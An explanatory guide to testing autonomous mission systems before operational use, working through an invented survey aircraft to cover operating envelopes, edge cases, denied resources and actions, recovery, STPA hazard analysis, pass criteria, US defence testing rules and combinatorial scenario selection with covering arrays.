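# Testing autonomous mission systems before operational use: scenario design, coverage and the readiness decision

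## What an autonomous mission system is and how it is tested before use

An autonomous mission system is a machine that carries out a task, such as surveying land, delivering supplies or patrolling a coast, without a person continuously controlling it. It may fly, drive, sail or orbit. Before an armed force or a company uses one, a test team has to find out how it behaves in ordinary conditions, in rare and extreme situations, when someone jams its signals or refuses it permission, and after a part fails. Makers of driverless cars and spacecraft face the same problem, but most of the public guidance is American and military. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, is a good place to begin.

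An invented example illustrates each kind of test. It is an unarmed survey aircraft that cruises at 60 metres per second, photographs three sites and flies home, with a radio link to one operator on the ground.

### Autonomy and automation

Automatic and autonomous systems pose different problems for a tester, although the two words are near-synonyms in everyday speech. An automatic system carries out a step that someone has fully specified in advance, such as holding an altitude of 500 metres or taking a picture every two seconds. An autonomous system is given a whole task and can carry it out without external control. For example, the operator of the invented aircraft asks for usable pictures of three sites, and the software works out the route, the timing and what to do if cloud covers the second site.

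Whether a system counts as autonomous is a matter of degree. The Department of Defense draws the line by complexity, and its guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules and the automation of tasks on machines that people operate. It covers software that learned from data as well as software that follows a large set of hand-written rules, since either can behave in ways that nobody specified beforehand.

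Artificial intelligence (AI) is one means of making a machine autonomous, and distinguishing the two helps testers decide what to measure. A team can test an image-recognition model by itself and count how often it identifies a site correctly, which the department calls a measure of performance. For the whole aircraft, the team needs measures of effectiveness, such as whether the flight produced three usable photographs and the aircraft returned with them. A model that recognises 99 sites in 100 is little help if the navigation software has led the aircraft into the wrong valley. The team therefore has to test the vehicle, its software, its links and the people who work with it as one system.

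### What the operator used to catch

According to the Department of Defense, the central difficulty is that no human operator is in continuous control, so the machine has to run the whole "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle on its own. The American fighter pilot John Boyd devised this cycle to describe how people act in combat, and engineers now use it to describe machines. In the invented aircraft, observing means collecting data from the satellite receiver, the airspeed sensor and the camera. Orienting means using those data to estimate where the aircraft is, how much fuel remains and whether the picture shows the right site. Deciding means selecting one of the available actions. Acting means carrying it out with the engine, the control surfaces and the camera, which changes what the sensors pick up next, and the cycle starts again.

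Suppose the satellite receiver gives a position two kilometres off. A pilot would look down, see a river where the map shows a road, and correct the error, even though no engineer designed that correction or wrote a requirement for it. Without a pilot, the error passes from observing into orienting, where it produces a wrong estimate, and then into a decision that suits the reported position but not the real one. The aircraft photographs three empty fields and logs the mission as complete. It also covers 3.6 kilometres every minute, so it may be well outside its permitted area before the operator sees anything odd on the screen.

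Testers therefore have to examine the steps inside the cycle as well as the result, because a good result can come from a bad estimate and luck. The guidebook's methods include "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what happens inside the software as it selects an action. The department warns that once a machine takes physical actions without human control, safety responsibilities and risks shift from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. There is no pilot to make up for a gap in the test programme during a mission, so the gap remains until someone finds it.

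The department lists other difficulties that make this worse, including requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test, and "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect. Testers therefore do not know how these components will perform in untested scenarios, and no team can test every scenario because the possible combinations of conditions far outnumber the runs it can carry out.

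### Four kinds of condition

A test team starts from the operating envelope, the stated conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. The car industry calls this the operational design domain. For the hypothetical aircraft, the envelope might be daylight, wind below 12 metres per second, no ice, and one region of the map.

Normal conditions lie inside the envelope with everything working, such as a light wind, good satellite reception, a working radio link and three sites in plain view. A team needs tests in these conditions as a baseline, and a system that fails them is not ready for harder ones.

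An edge case is a rare or extreme situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, near or beyond the limit of what the system handles. Low sun, wet ground and similar-looking farm buildings are each common, but together they might lead the example aircraft to photograph the neighbour's barn. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". By that definition, a team cannot show that a system is robust by testing it only within its intended operating conditions.

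"Denied" can describe a resource or an action. A denied resource is an input that the system normally relies on but that is now missing, false or jammed. The invented aircraft faces this when a jammer blocks satellite navigation between the first and second sites. A denied action is something the system could physically do but may not, because a rule forbids it or someone refuses permission. This happens when the operator refuses to let the aircraft cross a closed block of airspace on the shortest way home.

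The two tests call for nearly opposite behaviour. When the satellite signal is lost, the aircraft should find another way to navigate or give up safely. At the edge of the closed airspace, it is able to fly straight through but should stay out. Software that is very good at getting round obstacles could do well on the jamming test and badly on the airspace test. The two problems overlap when jamming of the radio link blocks the operator's answer, so the team has to decide beforehand whether silence counts as a refusal.

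Recovery means detecting a fault or a loss, reaching a safe state and, where the rules allow, resuming the mission. For example, if an engine-temperature sensor fails, the aircraft circles over open ground while its software switches to a spare sensor, then flies on to the third site. A safe state is one in which the system can wait or stop without unacceptable risk, and it depends on the situation. Circling over open ground is safe with half a tank of fuel, but with a nearly empty tank the aircraft could run out of fuel and crash.

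Edge cases, denials and faults can also occur together, and separate tests of each may miss what happens then. Suppose the invented aircraft uses its camera to navigate when satellit​e signals fail. It passes the jamming test at noon and the low-sun test with good satellite reception, but if the signal is jammed at sunset, it loses both satellite and camera navigation. A sensor could also fail while closed airspace blocks the route home, combining all four kinds of condition. Testers write such a case down as a scenario, which describes a starting situation, a sequence of events and a task in enough detail that they can run it again. Each scenario needs a pass criterion, a rule for deciding whether the behaviour was acceptable, which the team must set before the run.

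### From component tests to the fielding decision

Testing usually moves from cheap, artificial tests to expensive, realistic ones. The contractor's engineers first test the sensors, the flight software and the image model separately. For models that learn from data, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out who may see which data. Developers train the model on one dataset and tune it on another. They share a further test set with the government's testers, so that both sides judge the model on the same material. The testers also keep an independent test set that shares no items with the others. The developers never see it, so they cannot tailor the model to it. This set must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs.

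Simulation comes next and continues alongside all later stages. Engineers join the components in software and run far more missions than they could fly. The Department of Defense guidebook summarises a separate Pentagon instruction on simulation, which requires a model that supports a decision to be checked throughout its life and formally accredited for one specific use. A simulator accredited for flight in calm air, for example, cannot be used to draw conclusions about flight in storms.

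Live developmental testing comes next, to find problems while the developer can still fix them. The contractor does some of it, and independent government teams do the rest on test ranges. These tests can combine real vehicles, people in simulators and fully simulated entities, which is called live, virtual and constructive testing. The example aircraft could fly over an empty range while its software reacts to simulated air traffic.

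In operational testing, real users operate the system in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is fit for use. In the American armed forces, an operational test agency runs these trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the Pentagon cut sharply in 2025, oversees the more important ones. The testers report their findings to an official who decides whether to field the system.

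In practice the stages overlap, and the department wants them to overlap more. Under its general testing instruction, developmental testers already start work while others are still writing the requirements. According to the guidebook, these testers have often had a minimal role at that point for traditional systems. Starting early matters more for autonomous systems because engineers have to build the means of testing into the design. If the hypothetical aircraft doesn't record its position estimates, no later test can show why it went to the wrong field. Testing also continues after acceptance because both software and missions change.

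Responsibility for this testing is changing in the United States. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a new Pentagon portfolio office as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would go further and give a new robotics command its own operational test authority. According to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon wants its command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. An organisation that both tests and deploys a system will learn quickly from its users, but it will also be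 judging equipment that it is in a hurry to have.

### Which rules bind and which only advise

The strictest American rules apply to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires tests and approvals but, contrary to a number of news reports, does not ban these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Developers must check a weapon's hardware and software and put it through realistic developmental and operational tests, which include a search for unanticipated behaviour. The results must give "sufficient confidence", which the directive does not quantify, that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an engagement within the time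 and area its commander intended, or else breaks off or asks the operator.

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding. Some operator-supervised defences of bases and ships are exempt. The weapon is tested again after later software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work.

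None of this binds the invented survey aircraft, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. DoD Manual 5000.101 does apply to it, because the manual sets procedures for the operational testing of the department's AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or not. These procedures are mandatory unless the proper official approves an exception. Testers must evaluate the AI model as part of the whole system, together with the people who use it, and must assess the consequences of possible errors. But the manual as issued in December 2024 excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. The Department of Defense committed to extending the manual once test procedures for those methods mature. If the invented aircraft's route planner had learned by trial and reward in a simulator, the December 2024 version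 would contain no procedure for testing it, and the test team should check for a later version.

On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, which the order permits. The January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one, and there is no public sign that the testing rules have changed. The same order called for standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, to be published only "where appropriate".

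People disagree about what an update to the directive should fix. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied forces, and asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* instead criticizes the directive for having no specific testing protocols for AI. This is partly right, since the directive requires tests to show that the AI is robust and that developers can quickly reprogram it on new data, but doesn't specify how to do them.

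Outside the United States, the closest thing to a common standard is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the guidebook, 58 states have endorsed it, including Britain and France. These states accept that military AI should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing throughout its life. The declaration is a political commitment without the force of a treaty, and it contains no test procedures.

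The guidebook is the most practical of these documents and the least binding. The Department of Defense describes it as "not a directive". It recommends methods, including applying the weapons directive's testing principles to every autonomous system as good practice, but a programme can ignore all of it. Some programmes do treat advice as optional. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by Congress's auditors, who surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow the memo, and some were still young. But three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles.

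## Writing down what the system must do in each condition

A test can only show whether a system did what someone required of it, so the team starts with the requirements. According to a Department of Defense guidebook, engineers can usually specify an autonomous system's hardware, power supply and communications well enough, but often not its behaviour. The guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers with no background in autonomy may write detailed rules that conflict, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". If they forbid contact only with listed objects, the arm may hit something that isn't on the list. They may instead delete every requirement that looks untestable, which leaves the designer with a general aim and little idea of what the software has to do.

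### From the mission to single decisions

The department's remedy is to derive the requirements from the mission and to state which decisions the machine must make and in which conditions, what information it needs to make them, and how to judge whether a decision was good. The team needs a fuller description of the invented survey aircraft to do this.

The invented aircraft has fixed wings and one engine. It cruises at 60 metres per second, about 500 metres above the ground, and takes off with fuel for two hours. The three sites lie 40, 65 and 90 kilometres from its home runway, and closed airspace blocks the direct route home from the third. The aircraft carries a camera, a satellite receiver, an airspeed sensor and a radio. Its software can choose a route, take pictures, circle, return home and land. The operator can change the list of sites, grant or refuse entry to airspace and order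 a return, but can't steer by hand. The aircraft must stay inside its permitted area and land with at least ten minutes of fuel left.

The aircraft's mission is divided into tasks, which are to take off, fly to each site, photograph it, return and land. Each task requires decisions. At the second site, the software must decide whether the aircraft is in the right place and whether the picture is usable. If the picture is poor, it must also choose whether to try again, move on or go home. That choice depends on the fuel left, the wind, the length of the permitted route home and the time the third site will take. The software cannot choose well without an estimate of the wind. If the team writes down the information needed for each decision, they will notice that the estimate is missing before anyone builds the aircraft.

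This breakdown also helps testers explain failures. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, divide a machine's decisions into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action, and point out that testers cannot tell from a bad result alone which of these went wrong. If the invented aircraft skips the second site, it may have mistaken snow for cloud, overestimated the fuel it needed, or given the third site too much priority. If each step has its own requirement, such as a maximum error in the fuel estimate, testers can check the recorded data against it.

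In its guidebook, the Department of Defense advises teams to specify what the system should do and leave the method to the designer, because people tend to specify the method a human would use. But sometimes the method matters too. If an aircraft photographs the right farm but frightens a herd of cattle through a fence to do it, the mission has not succeeded. A human pilot would avoid the herd without being told, and the department warns that people leave such instructions out of plans they write for other people.

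### The operating envelope and its border

The operating envelope sets out the conditions for all these decisions. A common car industry pattern for writing one, from the PEGASUS research project, sorts conditions into six layers: road geometry, signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and digital information. For the invented aircraft, the equivalents are terrain, airspace rules, temporary closures, other aircraft, weather and radio signals. Each entry needs a limit and a way to measure it, so "light wind" should be written as something a tester can check, such as "wind below 12 metres per second at flight height, averaged over one minute". Testers later vary these conditions as factors when they choose scenarios.

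An envelope does not specify how the system should behave inside it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) tries to specify this for driverless vehicles. It distinguishes a manoeuvre, such as braking, from a behaviour, which has a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A behaviour with conditions and criteria attached is a "competency", which testers can check, for example changing lanes in rain at 105 kilometres per hour with a two-second gap. For each of 21 behaviours, the paper's template records what triggers it, when it starts and ends, what the vehicle must detect, how to measure success and which conditions alter the requirement. The paper presents its list as an illustration, and a team that covered all 21 behaviours could still miss one that its own vehicle needs. The template is more useful than the list, and it is easy to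 apply to "return home".

The edge of the envelope needs separate requirements, starting with how the system detects that it is leaving the envelope. The invented aircraft estimates the wind by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed, which it gets from the satellite receiver. When a jammer blocks the satellite signal, the aircraft can no longer determine whether the wind is within limits. The team therefore has to specify what the aircraft does when it cannot determine whether it is inside the envelope.

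The system also has to react before the aircraft reaches the edge of its permitted area. Suppose the invented aircraft flies straight at the edge with a tailwind of 12 metres per second. In a 30-degree bank, its turning radius is about 640 metres. The wind carries it roughly another 200 metres during the turn, a two-second software delay adds 140 metres, and its position estimate may be off by 50 metres. It therefore has to start turning a little over a kilometre before the edge.

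After detecting the exit, a system can hand over to a person, stop or return. Car regulators recently had to write down what a vehicle must do. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which is close to what is usually called a safe state in this field. Negotiators evidently found the wording hard to settle, since GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the fallback requirements among the passages they amended for the final version.

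A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air the way a car can often stop at the roadside. The invented aircraft can circle until its fuel runs low, and it can ask the operator to make a choice but cannot hand over the controls. It therefore usually has to return, and it may remain outside the envelope while it does. If the wind rises to 14 metres per second, for example, the whole flight home takes place above the limit of 12. The requirements therefore have to cover behaviour outside the envelope for at least as long as the aircraft needs to reach safety. They also need different thresholds for leaving and re-entering the envelope. With a single limit of 12, a wind that varied between 11.9 and 12.1 would make the aircraft repeatedly turn for home and back again until it ran low on fuel.

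### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A team that writes requirements from experience tends to cover the failures it has already seen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding others. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out the steps.

The team begins with losses, meaning anything the people concerned are unwilling to lose. For the invented aircraft, these are injury to people, loss of the aircraft and loss of the survey. The team then lists hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Three are enough here: the aircraft has too little fuel to reach a runway, it is in airspace it may not enter, or it is too close to the ground. "Engine failure" does not belong on the list because it is a cause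 of a hazard, and "unsafe flight" does not because it is too vague to analyse. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards.

Next the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The operator sends orders to the flight software and receives reports from it. The software sends commands to the engine and control surfaces and receives sensor data. Each controller, human or machine, acts on information about the situation that may be wrong, and the diagram shows where that information comes from.

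For each command, the team then looks for contexts in which it would be dangerous. Braking, for example, is right when an airliner lands but dangerous during a normal take-off. The handbook gives four ways a command can be unsafe, and "return home" can be unsafe in all four.

The software may fail to give the return command when it is needed. Suppose the radio link fails after the first site, and the rules require a return after 60 seconds of silence. If the receiver keeps repeating the last valid message, the software treats the link as working and the aircraft flies on. To test for this, the team cuts the link while the receiver repeats the old message, and checks that the aircraft turns for home within the time limit.

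A return command can itself create a danger. The straight line home from the third site crosses closed airspace, so an aircraft that responds by flying directly home would enter it. Testers would order a return from that site and, in another run, close another block of airspace mid-flight to see whether the route changes.

The command can also come at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The aircraft might turn towards home before it has climbed above a ridge, but it is more likely to turn too late. In still air, the 90 kilometres home from the third site take 25 minutes, so with a ten-minute reserve the software might wait until 35 minutes' fuel remains. But the permitted route around the closed airspace is 102 kilometres long, and a headwind of 12 metres per second cuts the ground speed to 48 metres per second. The flight then takes 35 minutes and 25 seconds, and the invented aircraft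 runs out of fuel 1.2 kilometres short of the runway. The test scenario should be a return from the third site with that headwind and detour, and the aircraft should start it with at least 45 minutes and 25 seconds of fuel, which covers the flight and the reserve.

Finally, the command might end too soon or last too long. If the radio link recovers ten minutes into a return, the software might cancel the return and head for the third site again with too little fuel to get there and then home. Or it might keep flying to the home runway after the operator has reported it blocked and named another. Testers can check for these failures by restoring the link halfway home in one run and closing the runway in another.

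Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst may still miss some contexts. Wijayratne (2024), in a presentation on using STPA for flight tests, says his team kept leaving timing out of its descriptions. The team had listed a pilot's control input as unsafe if it came before a fault-insertion program had finished, until someone noticed that the pilot should intervene if the program itself went wrong.

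Reversing each unsafe command gives a requirement. For a late return, the software must start the return while there is enough fuel to fly the permitted route in the current wind, with enough left for another ten minutes of flight. The final step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why the unsafe command might occur or why a correct one might have no effect. A late return could come from a fuel calculation that uses airspeed instead of ground speed or from an out-of-date airspace list, and each cause needs a different test.

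Causes often involve the operator as well. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an uncrewed aircraft that abandons a landing when it has too little fuel for another attempt. Its software infers a strong crosswind on the runway from sideways drift higher up. The operator's screen doesn't show this estimate, and a ground report gives the wind as acceptable, so the operator expects the aircraft to land and does not order a forced landing. If the operator requests another landing, the software aborts again. No component has failed, so tests that simulate the failure of one component at a time would not reveal the problem.

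The same presentation describes how the test squadron used STPA before neural networks flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, in July 2023. The squadron spent eleven days over three sessions on training and analysis. It found that the software limiting the networks' commands checked each command separately, so it could not block dangerous combinations or a growing oscillation. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether the network was in control. The Department of Defense counts 50 additional safety-critical issues and 49 changes to the test procedures, all after the aircraft had passed its mandatory safety reviews. This is good evidence that the reviews missed problems, but weaker evidence for STPA in particular, because no other team spent eleven days on the same aircraft with a different method.

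*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a broader trial that supports the same conclusion. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA applied the method to systems that had already gone through standard assessments. They found real flaws that independent teams had overlooked, and the organisers compared the results with safety events that the participants had not known about. However, Thomas is a co-author of the handbook, and many of the other findings are opinions from surveys. STPA also gives no probabilities, so testers end up with a long list of scenarios and need other grounds for deciding which to run first.

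### Judging behaviour when several answers are acceptable

Each scenario still needs a pass criterion. This is fairly easy for the return command, because running out of fuel is always wrong. It is harder when, for example, cloud covers the second site. The invented aircraft could circle for ten minutes, photograph the third site and come back, or go home with two pictures. A sensible operator might accept any of these, so the team cannot define a pass as one correct action. Shinde and colleagues trace a similar difficulty in driving to four conflicting aims: safety, compliance with rules, comfort and efficiency. The aircraft's aims conflict too, since always going home at the first cloud would keep it very safe but make it nearly useless for photographing the sites.

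Fixed limits are the simplest criterion. For example, the aircraft must land with at least ten minutes' fuel, stay out of closed airspace and bring back at least two usable pictures. Anyone can check such limits from the recorded data, and they leave open how the software meets them. But a landing with nine minutes and 59 seconds of fuel fails and one with ten minutes passes, although the two flights are practically the same. Fixed limits can also reward the wrong behaviour, since an aircraft that never takes off passes every run if the only limits concern safety.

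To avoid inventing a number, the team can give the same scenarios to trained operators and require the machine to do at least as well. The Department of Defense recommends this where standards for human proficiency exist, but cautions that they may not exist or may not suit a machine. Average error rates can also mislead. If 50 pilots each misidentify one site in 100, their mistakes are scattered. Sparrow and colleagues expect machines with the same design and training to fail in the same way, so 50 aircraft with that error rate might all photograph the wrong farm on the same morning.

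Expert scoring suits decisions that can't be judged against a simple limit, such as whether to wait for cloud to clear. According to the guidebook, some standards need expert interpretation, though this makes scoring less consistent. Experts may disagree, or mark down a good plan because no pilot would have chosen it. They may also judge by the outcome, so that the same decision to wait scores well if the cloud cleared and badly if it stayed. It helps to show the experts only what the aircraft's sensors had recorded at the time, have them score separately, and publish how often they agreed.

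The team can also check relations between paired runs, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. The team only needs to know how the two results should compare, not the right answer for either run. If the invented aircraft flies the same mission in simulation with a headwind of 4 metres per second on the way home and then with one of 10, it should not turn back with less fuel remaining in the stronger wind. However, two wrong answers can satisfy the relation, as they would if the aircraft turned back with far too little fuel both times. The relation itself may also be false. For example, the rule that more fuel should never mean fewer pictures fails if the extra weight slows the climb and the light fades before the third site. If the software makes random choices, one pair is weak evidence, so the team has to compare many runs of each kind.

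These methods work best together. Fixed limits can rule out anything that is never acceptable, paired simulation runs can expose inconsistency with little effort, and experts can concentrate on the smaller number of runs still in doubt.

### One task in each condition

The table below applies this to one of the invented aircraft's tasks, photographing the second site. In every row, the aircraft must also stay inside its permitted area and land with ten minutes of fuel left. All the figures are invented.

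| Condition | Required behaviour | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: clear view, wind of 5 m/s | Photograph the site and fly on to the third | Whole site in frame after no more than two passes; objects 20 cm across visible |
| Edge case: low sun, two similar farms 400 m apart | Use position as well as appearance; if still unsure, photograph both and mark the result as uncertain | Correct farm among the pictures; wrong farm never logged as certain |
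| Denied resource: jammer blocks satellite navigation | Navigate by camera; abandon the site and go home if the position error may exceed 300 m | Correct site photographed, or return begun within 60 s of the true error passing 300 m |
| Denied action: operator refuses entry to airspace over the site | Photograph from outside or skip the site; treat 30 s without an answer as a refusal | No entry at any time; third site attempted if fuel allows |
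| Recovery: camera freezes during the pass | Circle over open ground, restart the camera once, then resume or go home | Freeze detected within 5 s; no picture logged during it; next action begun within 3 min |

Filling in the cells reveals work that nobody had planned. To apply the criterion for jamming, the testers need to know the aircraft's true position while satellite navigation is unavailable, so they have to book a range with tracking radar. To meet the criterion for low sun, the software has to record its confidence, which requires a design change. The aircraft covers 1.8 kilometres during the 30 seconds of silence, so it has to request permission at least that far ahead, plus room to turn.

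### Vague requirements and disputed results

If nobody fills in the cells beforehand, the two sides will argue over them after the test. Suppose the contract for the invented aircraft requires it to "return promptly if the link is lost". During a test flight, the link fails over the third site, and the aircraft spends 90 seconds finishing its pictures before turning for home. The government's testers record a failure. The contractor replies that 90 seconds is prompt and that the customer wanted the pictures. The flight data can't settle this, because both sides agree about what the aircraft did. They have to negotiate a meaning for "promptly" when one side already knows which meaning would let the aircraft pass, and they may have to fly the test again.

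A tester who was there when that sentence was written would have asked how many seconds it allowed, because the tester would have had to plan a run for it. This is why the Department of Defense wants the test team present from the start, to check that requirements are complete, consistent and testable. The XQ-58A shows the problems that arise when testers join late. Bowers and Thomas report that the team could not easily change the altitude and speed limits at which the aircraft automatically disabled the neural network, so the only way to test the mechanism was to fly to the real limits. With adjustable limits, the team could have set a false floor high above the ground and tested against that. By then the design was fixed, and the squadron had to make up for some of its problems with extra procedures. The presentation calls these procedures heavy-handed and recommends doing the analysis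 during design.

Testers who are involved early may prefer whatever is easy to measure and push the requirements back towards over-detailed rules like those for the robot arm. The guidebook's advice to state the minimum capability needed partly guards against this. The guidebook also recommends keeping requirements flexible enough to accommodate unforeseen failures. A team can revise "promptly" from 60 seconds to 90 when users explain why they need the pictures, as long as it does so between tests and judges each flight by the version in force at takeoff.

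## Choosing the scenarios and measuring what they cover

A requirement such as "navigate by camera when a jammer blocks satellite navigation" applies to an enormous number of possible flights. The jamming can start anywhere on the route, last a minute or an hour, and coincide with strong wind, cloud or a failing sensor. The test team therefore needs a way to choose which flights to run and to measure what those flights leave untested.

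### From a sentence to a single run

Car engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail, a scheme associated with the German PEGASUS project. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario describes the same situation with parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, so a team can run it and repeat it.

For the invented survey aircraft, a functional scenario might be "the satellite signal fails on the way to the second site, in low sun and a crosswind". In the logical scenario, the jamming starts between 1 and 24 kilometres after the first site and lasts between 1 and 30 minutes. The sun is between 5 and 20 degrees above the horizon, and the crosswind is at most 12 metres per second. In one concrete scenario, the jamming starts after 9 kilometres and lasts 10 minutes, with the sun at 8 degrees and a crosswind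 of 7 metres per second. The team also has to record the fuel, the software version and the starting value of any random-number generator, because nobody can repeat the run exactly without them.

The separate levels let different people check the work: an operator can tell from the sentence whether the situation is realistic, and a specialist in jamming can correct the ranges without reading any code. The step from ranges to single runs is the hardest, because every logical scenario contains an unlimited number of concrete ones. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) report in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that the engineers who proposed the three levels had no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage using the usual methods of picking values, and recognized this themselves.

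### Factors and levels

Testers call each condition they vary a factor, and each value they give it a level. The Department of Defense lists dozens of possible factors for an autonomous system, including sun angle, humidity, snow, wildlife, radio traffic, enemy actions and the number of friendly vehicles nearby. It expects billions or trillions of combinations when distances and timings also vary.

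The operating envelope is the obvious place to start a list of factors. More factors come from the information needed for each decision and from the causes found in a hazard analysis, such as a receiver that keeps repeating an old message. A first list for the invented aircraft might look like this.

| Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | 2, 8, 11.5 and 13 m/s |
| Wind direction on the way home | Ahead, behind, left, right |
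| Height of the sun | 5, 15, 35 and 60 degrees |
| Cloud over the sites | None, thin, broken, solid |
| Nearest similar-looking building | None, or at 1,000, 400 or 150 m |
| Satellite signal | Clear, weak, jammed, falsified |
| Radio link | Working, delayed, intermittent, cut |
| Operator's answer about closed airspace | Yes, late yes, no, none |
| Fuel at take-off | 120, 100, 80 and 70 minutes |
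| Component fault | None, airspeed sensor, camera, engine-temperature sensor |

Levels are most useful close to the points where the behaviour should change. The wind limit is 12 metres per second, so levels of 11.5 and 13 test both sides of it. Evenly spaced levels of 0, 4, 8 and 12 would never take the aircraft outside its envelope. The Department of Defense warns that coverage becomes harder to achieve when testers define their inputs too broadly or too finely. "Bad weather" is too broad, because a failure could come from the wind or the cloud. Testing wind in steps of 0.1 metres per second would use up the whole budget, so those steps are too fine.

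Even this modest list gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If a simulator takes one minute to run each, the full set takes just under two years. A live flight to all three sites and back along the permitted route takes at least 53 minutes, so flying every combination would take more than a century.

### Why testers settle for pairs and triples

Most known software failures depend on far fewer than ten factors. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Any test that combines these two conditions can trigger the failure, whatever the other settings are.

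Kuhn works at NIST, the American government's standards institute, which studied such failures between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of them, progressively fewer involved three or more, and all or nearly all involved no more than six. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of the failures, two factors together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors gives close to the benefit of testing everything, but doesn't guarantee that every defect will be found.

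This evidence is useful but fairly limited. Kuhn cites six studies, calls them "certainly not conclusive", and notes that the errors in one of them, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, were planted for the study. The counts also cover only failures that somebody noticed and traced. A failure that occurs only under eight particular conditions would be rare and hard to explain, so it could easily be missing from the records.

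If testing factors in pairs is enough, the runs must cover 720 combinations, because ten factors form 45 pairs and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels. Each run covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 runs are needed. For triples, there are 120 sets of three factors with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 in total. Each run covers 120 of them, so at least 64 runs are needed.

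### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table of runs in which every combination of levels for any two factors (or three, or more) appears at least once. Suppose the invented aircraft has four factors with two levels each. There are 16 possible runs and 24 pairs of levels, and these five runs contain every pair.

| Run | Radio link after the first site | Sun | Satellite signal before the second site | Wind |
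|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut | Low | Jammed | Strong |
| 2 | Cut | High | Clear | Light |
| 3 | Working | Low | Clear | Light |
| 4 | Working | High | Jammed | Light |
| 5 | Working | High | Clear | Strong |

Five runs is the minimum for covering every pair, as NIST notes for four factors with two levels each. But the most dangerous pair, low sun and jamming, occurs only in run 1, where the radio link is also cut. After 60 seconds of radio silence the aircraft turns for home, about 3.6 kilometres beyond the first site, and may never reach the jamming. The plan can therefore cover 100% of the pairs without the aircraft facing this one, so testers have to calculate coverage from what happened in each run as well as from the plan. They can also test every combination of three conditions, which takes eight runs here and includes low sun and jamming with a working radio.

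With four levels per factor, the theoretical minimum of 16 runs can cover all pairs for up to five factors, so the full list of ten needs more. *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest arrays known at the time and lower bounds on their size. Later searches may have found smaller arrays. The times below assume that one-minute simulated runs are done one after another.

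| Combinations covered | Number of combinations | Fewest runs possible | Best known in 2010 | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 720 | At least 19 | 24 | 24 minutes |
| All triples | 7,680 | At least 76 | 112 | Just under 2 hours |
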